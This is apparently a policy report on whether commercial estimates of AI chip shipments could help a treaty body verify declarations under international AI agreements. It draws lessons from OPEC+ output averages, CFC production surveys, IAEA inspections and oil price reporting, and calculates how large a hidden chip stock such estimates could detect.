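If the errors in five estimates have a correlation of 0.5, averaging them reduces error only as much as averaging 1.7 independent ones would. If each estimate is typically off by 20%, their average will typically be off by about 15%, compared with 9% if they were independent. Users can't calculate the correlation without knowing which inputs the firms share.

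SemiAnalysis's and IDC's totals for Huawei in 2025 differ by less than 1%. If their errors were independent and typically around 15%, the totals would be that close only about 3% of the time. Both firms may be much more accurate than that, they may share a source, or the match may be luck. Luck is more plausible than it first appears because people notice the pairs that agree. If both firms published their methods, a reader could probably tell which explanation is right.

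Revisions are also hard to follow from outside. IDC lets clients cite only the latest edition of a tracker and treats preliminary data as internal. This stops companies from advertising with outdated figures, but it also stops clients from publishing comparisons of old and new numbers for the same quarter, which would show how much IDC had revised its estimates. SemiAnalysis subscribers can at least read an archive of update notes.

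Most published estimates are single numbers. IDC's rules for quoting a forecast allow people to cite the figures for the first and last years and the average growth rate between them, but don't mention error ranges.

### Which secrets are necessary

The reasons for secrecy apply unequally to the things that firms withhold:

| What firms withhold | Main harm from publishing it | Could they publish it? |
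|---|---|---|
| Contacts' names and employers | Contacts could lose their jobs or face prosecution | No |
| Exact figures from one contact | An employer could trace the leak | Rarely |
| Signals that are cheap to hide | Owners could hide them | Not while they are in use |
| Full tables of current estimates | The firm would lose sales | Yes, but perhaps only after a delay |
| Which figures came from the company itself | The company might stop cooperating | Usually |
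| Definitions of what they count | Slight help to rivals | Yes |
| Error ranges, past errors and revisions | The firm could look less reliable | Yes |

The research may be impossible without keeping sources secret, but withholding definitions, revisions and past errors is a commercial choice. DIGITIMES, for example, could state whether it counts the Ascend 950PR as a high-end chip without identifying its sources.

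Error ranges are slightly harder to publish safely. If a firm's range for one of Amazon's chips suddenly narrowed from 30% to 2%, Amazon might conclude that an employee or supplier was leaking and start looking for the source. The firm could avoid this by publishing ranges only for broader totals, or by assigning each estimate to one of a few wide error bands, such as within 10%, within 25% or above 25%.

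## International bodies that already use outside estimates

International bodies already act on estimates whose inputs their members can't fully inspect. Oil exporters use them to decide who has broken a production limit, and nuclear inspectors use them to decide where to look. Makers of ozone-depleting chemicals once let an accountant add up their confidential production figures, and traders settle oil contracts at prices that private firms estimate. These arrangements differ in how much depends on the estimate and who can check it.

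### Oil output: an average that settles who broke the quota

OPEC (the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries) and allies such as Russia, together known as OPEC+, limit how much crude oil each member may produce. A member that pumps too much has an obvious reason to report less than it pumped. OPEC+ therefore judges output by "secondary sources", a panel of outside organisations that estimate each country's production every month. MEES, an oil industry newsletter, explains that OPEC averages their estimates and treats the result as an independent judge of output:

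**overproduction = average of the secondary sources' estimates − quota**

Most of the panel are commercial firms. Energy Aspects (2025), whose subsidiary OilX joined that year, says it combines ordinary oil statistics with satellite and shipping data. Wood Mackenzie told Energy Voice that OPEC had appointed it after "a due diligence process", so OPEC may have looked at the firm's methods. But member countries and the public mostly see only the average, which looks very precise. Argus Media's *Opec sticks to oil demand forecasts* (2026), for example, gave OPEC+ output in January 2026 as 42.448 million barrels a day.

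Iraq shows how much can depend on this average. In June 2024 its limit was 4 million barrels a day:

| Iraq's output in June 2024 | Million barrels a day |
|---|---|
| State marketing firm Somo, excluding Kurdistan | 3.83 |
| Average of the secondary sources | 4.19 |
| Platts, one of the secondary sources | 4.22 |

The first two figures come from Argus Media's *Iraq's Opec+ compliance challenges are not going away* (2024). By Somo's count, Iraq was 170,000 barrels a day under its limit, but the quota covers the whole country, including the semi-autonomous Kurdish region. Argus Media reported that the region stopped releasing production data after a pipeline dispute in March 2023, and that Iraqi officials said this made it harder to comply. S&P Global (2024) reported that Iraq nevertheless accepted that it had produced 184,000 barrels a day too much, and promised to make up for the excess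 with extra cuts by September 2025. The outside estimate settled a question the Iraqi government could not answer from its own data.

Russia accepted a similar finding that summer. Its energy ministry noted that independent sources had assessed the country's output, and it sent OPEC a schedule of cuts, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPEC Receives Compensation Plans from Iraq, Russia and Kazakhstan*.

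Members can accept such findings partly because the penalty is mild. OPEC+ asks a country that overproduces to compensate by cutting output later, and the country may not do it. Argus Media (2025) assessed Iraq's April 2025 output at 3.94 million barrels a day, which was below its formal quota of 4.01 million but almost 50,000 above the 3.89 million it had agreed to produce after compensation cuts.

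Averaging outside estimates also doesn't resolve what the members meant to limit. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises oil-importing countries, estimated Saudi production in June 2025 at 9.8 million barrels a day, about 430,000 above its target. The Saudi energy ministry replied that it had supplied only 9.352 million to the market, in line with its target. S&P Global's *OPEC sees strong demand for its barrels* (2025) explained that "supply to market" excludes oil that goes into storage. Platts estimated production at 9.54 million. Saudi Arabia was therefore well over its target or just within it, depending on whether the target applied to oil pumped or oil sold.

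### Replacing the sources

OPEC+ chooses the organisations that judge its members, and it has twice removed some of them. On 31 March 2022, OPEC ministers replaced the IEA with two consultancies, Wood Mackenzie and Rystad Energy. The change took effect immediately, according to the decision quoted by MEES.

Insiders gave several reasons. One told Argus Media's *IEA hits back after its data are ditched by Opec+* (2022) that the IEA had "compromised their technical analysis to fit their narrative", and another disliked its political position. The IEA had recently criticised OPEC+ for doing too little about high energy prices. The most specific complaint, in Argus Media's account, was that the IEA had made large revisions to its current and past figures for oil demand. But the panel's job is to estimate members' production, and an error about demand says little about that. (Argus had a stake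 in the story, since it was on the panel itself.)

Shortly after OPEC+ dropped the IEA as a source, the IEA defended its data and began publishing its monthly survey of OPEC+ production free of charge, which made the data easier for outsiders to check.

In February 2025 OPEC+ stopped using estimates from Rystad and the US government's Energy Information Administration (EIA), and added Kpler, OilX and ESAI as sources. Members adopted the change unanimously, and the ministers' statement, quoted by BOE Report, cited "thorough analysis" by OPEC's staff. President Trump had just called on OPEC to bring down prices, but one OPEC+ source said the problem was that the EIA hadn't been providing what the group needed.

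Replacing a source can change whether a country is judged to have complied, even if its output stays the same. Suppose six sources put a country's output at 4.00, 4.00, 4.02, 4.02, 4.04 and 4.16 million barrels a day. The average is 4.04 million, which is 40,000 above a quota of 4 million. If OPEC+ replaces the highest source with a firm that estimates 4.00, the excess falls to about 13,000. The average doesn't show whether the highest source was wrong or was the only one to notice a hidden export route.

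A firm that wants to keep its selection by OPEC+ also has a reason not to annoy the group. Rystad's chief executive publicly welcomed the firm's selection in 2022, and Energy Aspects called its own a "prestigious recognition". There is no public evidence that any firm has adjusted its estimates to keep this status, but the arrangement provides no way to rule it out.

Replacing sources doesn't necessarily make those on the new panel independent of each other. S&P Global noted that two of the sources OPEC kept in 2022, Platts and IHS Markit, belonged to the same company. If they shared data, OPEC's average counted that data twice.

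### Oil capacity: an assessment that members rejected

In November 2025 OPEC+ gave outside firms a more powerful role by hiring consultants to measure each member's maximum sustainable capacity. It would base its 2027 quotas on that capacity. Argus Media's *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025) gives the definition of this capacity as the highest average output that a country can reach within 90 days and then sustain for a year, allowing for planned maintenance.

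The Texas firm DeGolyer and MacNaughton was to assess most members, but because of sanctions, a non-US firm was to assess Russia and Venezuela. According to Argus, OPEC+ would use the secondary sources' estimate of Iran's average production from August to October 2026. But DeGolyer and MacNaughton's *OPEC+ keeps output increase on hold, approves new quota system* (2025) says Iran would supply domestic figures. If Argus is right, Iran's number measures what the country produced during a war rather than what it could produce.

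Members began to dispute the results before OPEC+ could use them. Iraq says it can sustain 5.2 million barrels a day. *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the assessor's figure was 5 million. *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026) reports 4.9 million, so outsiders don't know the exact figure Iraq is rejecting. Kazakhstan also says its capacity was assessed too low.

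OPEC's secretary general called the process "independent and objective", but that didn't persuade Iraq, which has warned that it may leave unless it gets a higher quota. The threat is credible because Angola left in 2024 after a dispute over its target, and the United Arab Emirates left in May 2026. Ministers met on 29 November 2026 and endorsed the assessments as a reference but put off using them, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ delays output decision amid shipping cost concerns*. Members that object can talk to the consultants until the end of March, and ministers will decide on new output levels by 6 June 2027.

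Iraq accepted an average of output estimates from firms that had no access to its oilfields, but rejected a capacity assessment by a firm that OPEC+ had hired to examine them. One reason is that a capacity estimate has higher stakes. It affects a country's quota for at least a year, whereas an output estimate affects how much the country must cut to make up for overproducing in a given month.

Capacity is also harder to observe. Analysts can count tankers leaving a port, but not oil that a country could have pumped and didn't. Jorge Leon, an analyst at Rystad, pointed out that every country with a shortfall can credibly call it temporary. Estimates also depend on how capacity is defined. The EIA counts the output a country could theoretically reach within a year, without disruptions. When it adopted new definitions and updated its information, its estimate of OPEC's capacity in 2025 rose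 by 370,000 barrels a day, although its estimates of actual output hardly changed.

### Ozone: an accountant's totals and the air itself

In the 1970s, scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, were damaging the ozone layer. To calculate the damage, they needed to know how much CFC the world produced, but the manufacturers were competitors and did not want to show one another their sales.

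Fluorocarbon producers kept their individual figures confidential by reporting to an accounting firm. For the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1982), 20 companies and their subsidiaries returned questionnaires directly to Alexander Grant & Company. The firm published the companies' names, their combined production for each year since 1931, and their combined sales by use and by hemisphere, but not the output of individual companies such as Du Pont or Hoechst.

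This protected each company as long as at least three of them made a given chemical. With only two, either could subtract its own output from the total and learn the other's.

The accountants stated that they had made "no attempt to independently verify" the answers. The published error range for CFC-12, about 1% of total production since 1931, came from the companies' own estimates of their errors and covered only the companies that took part. For the Soviet Union, the survey used published production figures for 1968–1975, which had grown by 18% a year, and assumed the same growth afterwards. It set Eastern Europe at 15% of the Soviet figure and China at zero.

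These assumptions had a large effect on the trend:

| CFC-12 production, million pounds | 1974 | 1981 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting companies | 976.2 | 774.5 |
| Companies in India and Argentina | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, estimated | 63.9 | 213.5 |
| World total | 1,043.8 | 990.4 |

The reporting companies cut production by 21%, but the world total fell by only 5%. If Soviet and East European output had stopped growing in 1975, the world total would have fallen by 18%. A reader could work this out because the survey stated its assumptions, though it kept the companies' figures confidential.

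Governments reported separately from industry. After a conference in Munich in December 1978, the UN Environment Programme asked all governments for their annual production of the same two chemicals, according to UNEP. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that phased out CFCs, later made such reports compulsory. The industry survey continued under the Alternative Fluorocarbons Environmental Acceptability Study (AFEAS) and grew to cover more chemicals. AFEAS's *Production, sales and atmospheric release of fluorocarbons through 1995* was meant to give scientists data on how much reached the atmosphere, and did not determine whether any country had complied with the treaty.

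AFEAS also had to estimate how much of each chemical had escaped, because a refrigerator or a sheet of foam can hold CFCs for decades. It calculated that CFC-12 emissions in 2000 were about 2.7 times the amount the producers made that year. Emissions would therefore continue long after factories closed, and those from a new illegal factory could be mistaken for leaks from old products.

Scientists eventually found such production by measuring the air. The principle is simple:

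**emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed naturally**

Suppose sunlight destroys 100,000 tonnes of a chemical in the atmosphere each year. If the amount in the air falls by only 40,000 tonnes in a year, someone or something must have released 60,000 tonnes. The calculation doesn't require any company or government to cooperate.

Montzka and colleagues used this approach in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018). Countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11 since 2006, so its concentration should have kept falling steadily, but after 2012 the decline slowed by about half. The researchers calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, and concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern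 hemispheres had also grown, which suggested a source in the north.

Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to locate emissions that could not be traced to a country from the world total alone. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019) reports that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This rise accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. Too few stations were close enough to other possible sources to explain the rest.

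Meanwhile, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11. China inspected factories and closed illegal plants, though the quantities it reported seizing were tiny compared with the emissions. Global emissions then fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their earlier level. The measurements had exposed a violation that the industry survey and the governments' reports could not have revealed, because both depended on producers admitting what they made. But the first warning was published more than five years after emissions began to rise.

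### Nuclear: tips that lead to inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether countries without nuclear weapons are keeping their nuclear material for peaceful use. Each country declares its material and facilities, and inspectors check the declaration. Because a country could leave out a secret site, the IAEA also buys commercial satellite images, reads scientific papers and trade records, and receives intelligence from governments.

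Under the 1997 model for the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access, the IAEA must let a country explain any conflict between this information and its declaration. The IAEA must normally do this before requesting access to a site, and it may not draw a conclusion until the country has had a chance to explain. Inspectors can then visit and take samples.

Iran is the best-known recent case. In 2018 Israel took a large archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran and shared material from it with the IAEA. Inspectors visited one undeclared location in 2019 and, after months of Iranian refusals, two more in 2020. Samples from all three contained man-made uranium particles. In a published 2025 statement to the IAEA's Board of Governors, the agency's chief said Iran had repeatedly failed to give technically credible answers and had tried to clean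 up the locations. He concluded that the sites had been part of an undeclared nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. On 12 June 2025 the Board voted 19 to 3 that Iran had broken its obligations, with Russia and China among those against.

The intelligence helped the IAEA decide where to look, and the agency's own samples provided the strongest evidence. But the uranium particles alone do not show that the sites formed one organised programme. The IAEA based that conclusion on "all available safeguards-relevant information", which can include documents from other governments.

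Critics object to this last step in a diplomatic statement reproduced by Iran Watch. They call information from third parties "not a reliable source" for the IAEA's conclusions. They also argue that the Board closed all the open questions about Iran in 2015, and that the agency can't judge whether a country has undeclared activities unless the Additional Protocol is in force there. The last two arguments don't rule out the samples as evidence, because the archive appeared only after 2015 and Iran was still applying the protocol when inspectors took the samples in 2019 and 2020.

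Russia makes a broader demand. *Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*, delivered at the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, says that the IAEA may use only information whose credibility its staff will defend in open debate. It also calls the IAEA's "state-level" approach "merely an experiment" until the agency's Board has received a full report and decided on it. Under this approach, the IAEA plans inspections for each country as a whole, using everything it knows about that country, instead of applying a standard checklist to each facility. Russia's UN mission expressed "serious concerns" about the approach in 2025. Argentina, Brazil and Iran were among the countries that questioned it when the IAEA explained it to the Board in 2013 and 2014.

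Past cases give Russia's objection some weight, though Russia also has political reasons to defend Iran. In 2003 the US gave the IAEA documents that supposedly showed Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. The agency examined them and told the UN Security Council within weeks that they were not authentic. In 2008 it reported that it had received much of its information about Iran's alleged weapons research only in electronic form and was not authorised to give Iran copies, so Iran could not examine the documents it was being asked to explain.

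Russia's rule would protect countries from accusations of this kind, but it would also exclude many useful tips, because governments often can't defend intelligence in public without exposing its source. Market analysts have the same problem with their contacts. The IAEA can partly avoid the problem by using a secret tip to choose where to look and its own samples to support an accusation.

Inspectors can check outside information only if they are allowed into the sites. In 1992 the IAEA's samples suggested that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared, and US satellite images showed two sites that might hold the waste. The agency showed the images to its Board in February 1993 and demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

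Inspectors also don't control what governments do with their findings. Israel attacked Iran the day after the Board's vote in 2025. Kondratenkov accused the US and Israel of using non-proliferation as a pretext for later strikes on nuclear sites that the IAEA was monitoring.

### Oil prices: secret sources, reviewed methods

Price reporting agencies such as Platts and Argus estimate what a cargo of oil is worth on a given day. Many oil contracts use their figures to set prices, so an error makes buyers pay too much or sellers receive too little. The agencies collect trades, bids and offers from companies that take part voluntarily, and sometimes have to use judgment because few cargoes have changed hands.

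In 2011 the leaders of the G20 asked for better oversight of these agencies. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), an association of market regulators, responded with its *Principles for Oil Price Reporting Agencies* (2012). Under the principles, an agency should:

- publish its method, including how it ranks different kinds of evidence and when it uses judgment
- explain each price briefly, including how many trades it used and how far it relied on judgment
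- keep records for at least five years of the data it received, the judgments it made and any data it excluded
- let an independent third party consider complaints that it has not resolved
- have an independent outside reviewer check every year whether it followed its method and the principles, and publish the result.

An oil price agency doesn't have to tell the public which company supplied each piece of data, but its reviewer can inspect the internal records, and regulators can ask for them. Readers who never see the inputs can still learn that someone without a stake in the price has compared them with the published method. IOSCO cannot force agencies to comply, though regulators could impose binding rules if they didn't. The main oil price agencies had reviews done within the first two years.

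These reviews check the agency more than the companies that supply its data. In May 2013 the European Commission searched the offices of Platts and several oil companies because it suspected that companies had given Platts distorted prices. It dropped the oil part of the investigation in 2015 but kept investigating ethanol. In 2021 it fined the Spanish company Abengoa €20 million for coordinating its trading with others between 2011 and 2014 to influence Platts's ethanol prices. If traders arrange real deals to mislead an agency, the agency can follow its method perfectly and still publish a wrong price, and a reviewer who sees only the agency's records may be unable to detect the error.

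The principles apply only to prices that financial contracts refer to, so they don't cover estimates of production. They give Argus and Platts an outside reviewer for their oil prices but don't require one for the output estimates the two firms give OPEC+.

### Who decides, and who has seen the inputs

The cases differ most in whether the estimate settles a matter by itself or only leads someone to investigate, and in whether anyone independent has seen what went into it:

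| Estimate | What it does | Who outside the estimator sees the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| OPEC+ output average | Settles whether a member exceeded its quota | Perhaps OPEC's staff, when they choose sources |
| OPEC+ capacity assessment | Was meant to set future quotas | The assessed country knows its own data |
| CFC industry survey | Informs scientists | An accountant, who did not verify them |
| Measurements of CFC-11 in the air | Prompt an investigation | Other scientists |
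| Outside information used by the IAEA | Prompts questions and requests for access | Sometimes nobody |
| Oil price assessments | Set what buyers pay | An outside reviewer and, on request, regulators |

The IAEA can use a document that the accused country has never seen because it doesn't need the document as proof. If the document is false, the result is an unnecessary question or visit. Objections grow when the agency also uses such information to support its conclusion. Oil price agencies have no inspection to fall back on, because their figure is final for everyone whose contract uses it, so the outside reviewer is more important.

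OPEC+ is the exception. It uses an average of outside estimates of members' output to decide whether they have complied, although no independent reviewer has seen the inputs. Members tolerate this under unusual conditions, since they chose the sources together and can replace them, and a country that loses a dispute over its output only has to promise to pump less later. When OPEC+ asked members to accept an outside number that would limit their income for a year or more, Iraq held up the decision.

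## What a treaty body could do with these numbers

Most published proposals for AI agreements need three counts: the chips factories produce, the chips each country already has, and the clusters large enough to train a powerful model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals. Seven include a register of chip locations, six track chip production and two cap it. To find undeclared chips, the proposals would use satellites, electricity records, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. None of the measures it compares is a market analyst's estimate.

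### How small a hidden stock matters

The strictest of these proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that wants to postpone the development of AI much smarter than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and prohibiting anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

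A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would reach the banned amount of computation in under three hours, one of 1,000 in 12 days, and one of 100 in about four months. Scher and colleagues therefore want monitoring to begin on the first day at every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents, by day 10 at those above 1,000, and by day 100 at those above 100. Two of the other proposals would limit a cluster's speed to 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ operations per second, as well as limiting the size of a training run. At the H100's peak 8-bit speed, those speed limits correspond to roughly 5,000 and 50,000 chips.

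A cap on how many chips a country owns would be easier to check than a rule about what the chips do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research organisation RAND, points out that such a cap requires only a declaration of what each party owns and a check that nobody has large undeclared clusters. Rules about use would also require records of what ran on each chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that simple records of this kind can mislead, because an owner could split one workload so that it looks like several. Shipment estimates contain no information about use, so they could help most with caps.

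### How researchers already use the estimates

Verification researchers use commercial estimates, mostly for rough calculations. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compared its dataset with press reports of how many chips large companies owned at the end of 2024, and found that the dataset covered 14% to 16% of those chips. It warned that the public estimates "cannot be verified". They also conflict. One set of reports put Nvidia's H100 shipments at about 2 million for 2024, while another report put production at up to 1.5 million in the last quarter alone. The paper found no trustworthy public estimate of how many custom chips Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had deployed, although the press had already reported Omdia's figures.

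Baker and colleagues used a press estimate of 1.5 to 2 million H100s shipped in 2024 to show that monitoring every chip would take millions of devices. An error of a third wouldn't change that conclusion. When they ranked ways of catching violations, they classed news reports, information from data center suppliers and financial audits as supplementary, because each covers too little or is too easy to evade. A commercial chip estimate combines similar kinds of evidence, so it probably belongs in the same class.

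Koopmanschap and Barten use an estimate for a more demanding purpose, which is to set a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. They start from Epoch AI's total of 20.2 million chips, of which it had traced 15.7 million to an owner. They expect that researchers could also trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million chips, which they use as the limit. The figures are probably H100-equivalents rather than chips, since Epoch AI's total in that unit is also about 20 million. A more serious problem is that the limit is only valid if the world total is exact. If the true total were 5% higher, there would be another million H100-equivalents that nobody had counted.

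### Setting a baseline

A baseline is the stock of chips that exists when an agreement starts. *The Closing Window* (2026) urges states to identify stockpiles of AI chips now, at home and abroad, before the hardware becomes too difficult to track. Commercial estimates suit this purpose well, because SemiAnalysis's quarterly figures go back to 2021 and commercial firms collected their data when no treaty gave owners a reason to hide chips. An estimate that is a third too high or too low could still help a treaty body decide how many inspectors to hire and where to send them first.

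A baseline that determines what a country may keep has to be much more accurate, especially if the agreement requires deep cuts rather than a freeze. If a country has 100 chips and the baseline misses five, destroying 90% of the 95 counted chips leaves it with 9.5 of those plus the five uncounted ones. It then has 14.5 chips instead of the intended 10, or 45% too many. With a 99% cut, it keeps almost six chips instead of one.

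It also matters who gains from the error. Two rivals might accept a baseline that is 10% too low for both, but not one that is right for one and 30% too low for the other. Uneven errors are likely because estimates of Nvidia's chips start from audited revenue, while those of Huawei's chips don't.

### Checking whether declarations are complete

Once the parties have declared their chips, the treaty body could add up the declarations and compare the sum with an outside estimate:

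**gap = estimated stock − declared stock**

If everyone is honest, any gap between a party's declaration and the estimate comes from the estimate's error. The body has to decide how large a gap should raise an alarm. With a lower threshold, it would catch more cheats but also accuse more honest parties. A common compromise is to accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 1.645 times the estimate's standard error (roughly, the typical size of its error).

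When the hidden stock equals the threshold, the error is as likely to push the gap below the threshold as above it, so the body has an even chance of noticing the stock. The table applies this to the world and to one country.

| H100-equivalents | World | One country |
|---|---|---|
| True stock (assumed) | 20 million | 530,000 |
| Standard error (assumed) | 10%, or 2 million | 30%, or 159,000 |
| Hidden stock with an even chance of detection | 3.3 million | about 260,000 |
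| Hidden stock with a 95% chance of detection | 6.6 million | about 520,000 |
| Chance of an alarm if 100,000 are hidden | 5.5% | about 15% |

Hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents from a worldwide estimate raises the chance of an alarm only from 5% to 5.5%, because they make up 0.5% of the stock and the estimate has an error of 10%. Yet in an afternoon, a cluster of that size could exceed the limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

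The world stock in the table is Epoch AI's estimate of all chips sold so far, without subtracting retired chips. The country's stock is Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power of Huawei's 2025 output. The table uses it as an example of a medium-sized national stock; China's real stock is larger because it includes Nvidia chips and older Ascends. Both standard errors are assumptions. Epoch AI gives the Huawei figure a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000, which implies a standard error of about 10%. The table uses 30% because published counts of those chips differed fourfold, and Epoch AI's interval mainly reflects the counts it found credible.

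As a shortcut, a hidden stock has an even chance of detection if it equals half the width of the estimate's 90% interval. For the Huawei figure, that is 85,000. For Nvidia chips smuggled into China, which Epoch AI puts at between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, it would be 650,000 if the range is a 90% interval. So even a treaty body that fully trusted the published ranges could miss very large stocks.

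The body can also start with the amount of hidden stock it wants to detect and calculate how accurate the estimates must be. To have an even chance of noticing 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents, it would need a standard error of at most 0.3% for the world or 11% for the country. For 10,000, it would need at most 0.03% or 1.1%. The few tests against disclosed numbers found some errors of 15% and one of 79%, so only the 11% target looks achievable, and only for companies with good public accounts.

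All this assumes that the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. If the firm's method consistently gave a world total 10% too high, honest parties would set off the alarm 26% of the time instead of 5%. If it gave a total 10% too low, the hidden stock that the test had an even chance of detecting would rise from 3.3 million to 5.3 million. A consistent error would recur in the next quarter's estimate, so repeating the test wouldn't expose it.

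Waiting makes the problem worse. The world's computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so a constant percentage error represents more computing capacity each year. Scher and colleagues also cite a trend in which better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. If both trends continued, the smallest stock the test could detect would grow about tenfold a year relative to the smallest stock that mattered. An agreement that froze chip production and restricted research would slow both trends.

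### Averaging several firms

An obvious improvement is to buy estimates from several firms and average them. This helps less when the firms share sources or copy one another, because averaging doesn't shrink the errors they have in common. If each of *n* firms has a standard error of *s*, and the errors of any two firms have a correlation of *r*, then:

**standard error of the average = s × √(r + (1 − r) ÷ n)**

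The error never falls below *s* × √*r*, no matter how many firms the body pays. The table shows how this limit affects the world test, again assuming a standard error of 10% for each firm.

| Correlation between firms' errors | Detectable with one firm | With five firms | With unlimited firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 million | 1.5 million | no lower limit |
| 0.5 | 3.3 million | 2.5 million | 2.3 million |
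| 0.8 | 3.3 million | 3.0 million | 2.9 million |

A hidden stock is "detectable" if it has an even chance of being detected. If the correlation between firms' errors is 0.5, averaging five firms' estimates achieves most of the error reduction possible from averaging, but the smallest detectable stock is still 25 times the size of a hidden stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents.

The correlation is unknown, and estimates for Huawei's Ascend 910B in 2024 show why a body would struggle to measure it. SemiAnalysis and the broker Bernstein both put output at 450,000, the Chinese news site 36kr reported about 400,000, and the Financial Times reported 200,000. The average of the four is 375,000. If SemiAnalysis and Bernstein had the same source, the body should count them once, and the average falls to 350,000. If the Financial Times was wrong and the body excludes its figure, the average rises to 433,000.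 Epoch AI settled on roughly 400,000. Huawei has never published a count, so the body couldn't check which treatment was best.

The formula leaves out one advantage of a panel, which is that a government or company trying to change the result would have to influence several firms instead of one. This is particularly true if the body uses the median, because a single extreme estimate can't move it far.

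### Starting an inquiry

A test can be less accurate if an alarm leads only to questions. Suppose the body tests 100 declarations like the one for the country above, and five of the countries are each hiding 260,000 H100-equivalents. It should expect alarms for two or three of those five and for about five of the 95 honest countries, so about two alarms in three would be false. That would be intolerable as a basis for sanctions, but it is much better than chance for choosing whom to question, because about one alarm in three would identify a cheat, compared with one in 20 countries picked at random.

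Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier with an unclear finding should first ask for clarification. If that fails, it would investigate the facility or organisation more closely, and then use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. In extreme cases it could demand that a party switch off some or all of its clusters while the investigation continues. A commercial estimate could justify a request for clarification and perhaps a closer investigation. Switching off clusters would be very expensive, so it should require evidence the party can respond to.

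If questions are easy to ask and answer, the body could accept more false alarms. At a 20% false alarm rate, the country's hidden stock needs to be only about 134,000 for an even chance of detection. But parties stop taking questions seriously if the body asks too many. Most of the errors come from the method rather than from chance, so the same honest countries might also have to explain the same nonexistent chips every year.

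Details in the paid models will probably be more useful for inquiries than national totals. Suppose a model shows 90,000 accelerators going to a cloud company that has declared 60,000. The difference is far too small to show up in the world total, but the body can ask the company for its invoices and the server maker for its delivery records. If the model is wrong, the invoices will show that, and the inquiry will have taken a few weeks.

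Such leads would be most valuable for small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. In the test they cite, software searching satellite images for data centers found every one above that size and missed all four below it. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, a data center can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket. An owner could therefore spread 100,000 H100-equivalents over 100 such sites, and neither satellites nor a world total would be likely to reveal them. The total becomes informative at 3.3 million, which would require 3,300 such sites, each with staff, electricity contracts and deliveries that someone might report.

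Spreading chips across many sites also makes training less efficient, so it takes more hardware in total, as *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out. A register covering most of the world's chips would therefore make this kind of evasion difficult. But methods for combining different kinds of hardware are improving, and an evader could add older, unregistered chips to a registered cluster. A treaty body could use estimates of past shipments to gauge how many such chips there might be.

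### Proving a violation

To prove a violation, the body needs evidence of where particular chips are, who controls them and why the declaration should have included them. Even an accurate national total can't provide this. If the estimate for the country above exceeded its declaration by 300,000 chips, the extra chips could be in a secret data center, a warehouse or another country, or they might not exist.

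To keep false accusations to no more than one per thousand tests, the body would also have to ignore any gap smaller than about 490,000 H100-equivalents for the country, which is nearly its whole stock, or 6.2 million for the world. The accused government would be right to complain that it couldn't examine the inputs. OPEC+ members accept findings based on such estimates, but a member found to have overproduced usually only has to promise to pump less later.

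A treaty body could use a commercial estimate to decide where to send inspectors, but it should base any accusation on what the inspectors find. Serial numbers, sales contracts and the chips themselves are evidence that the accused can inspect and dispute.

### A volume cap that relies on the seller

The United States already has a rule that limits chip volumes and relies on the seller's count. The Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, set out the rule in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It covers exports to China and Macau of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips. To have a licence application considered case by case rather than presumptively refused, an exporter must show that it will send China and Macau no more than half of what it has shipped to US customers for use in the US. The comparison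 covers each product since its launch. If Nvidia had delivered one million H200s to American users, it could export up to 500,000 to China and Macau.

The exporter reports the number of units shipped in the US and supplies evidence that it is within the 50% limit. The rule measures that limit in total processing performance, a US government measure of chip speed, but counting chips gives the same result because the rule compares quantities of the same product. An independent laboratory must test samples from every shipment to check the chips' specifications, but it does not check the volume.

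For its own export cap, the US government chose to use the seller's records rather than an analyst's model. The bureau says it will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by any method it considers appropriate, so it could compare Nvidia's figures with a commercial estimate, but the rule doesn't mention one.

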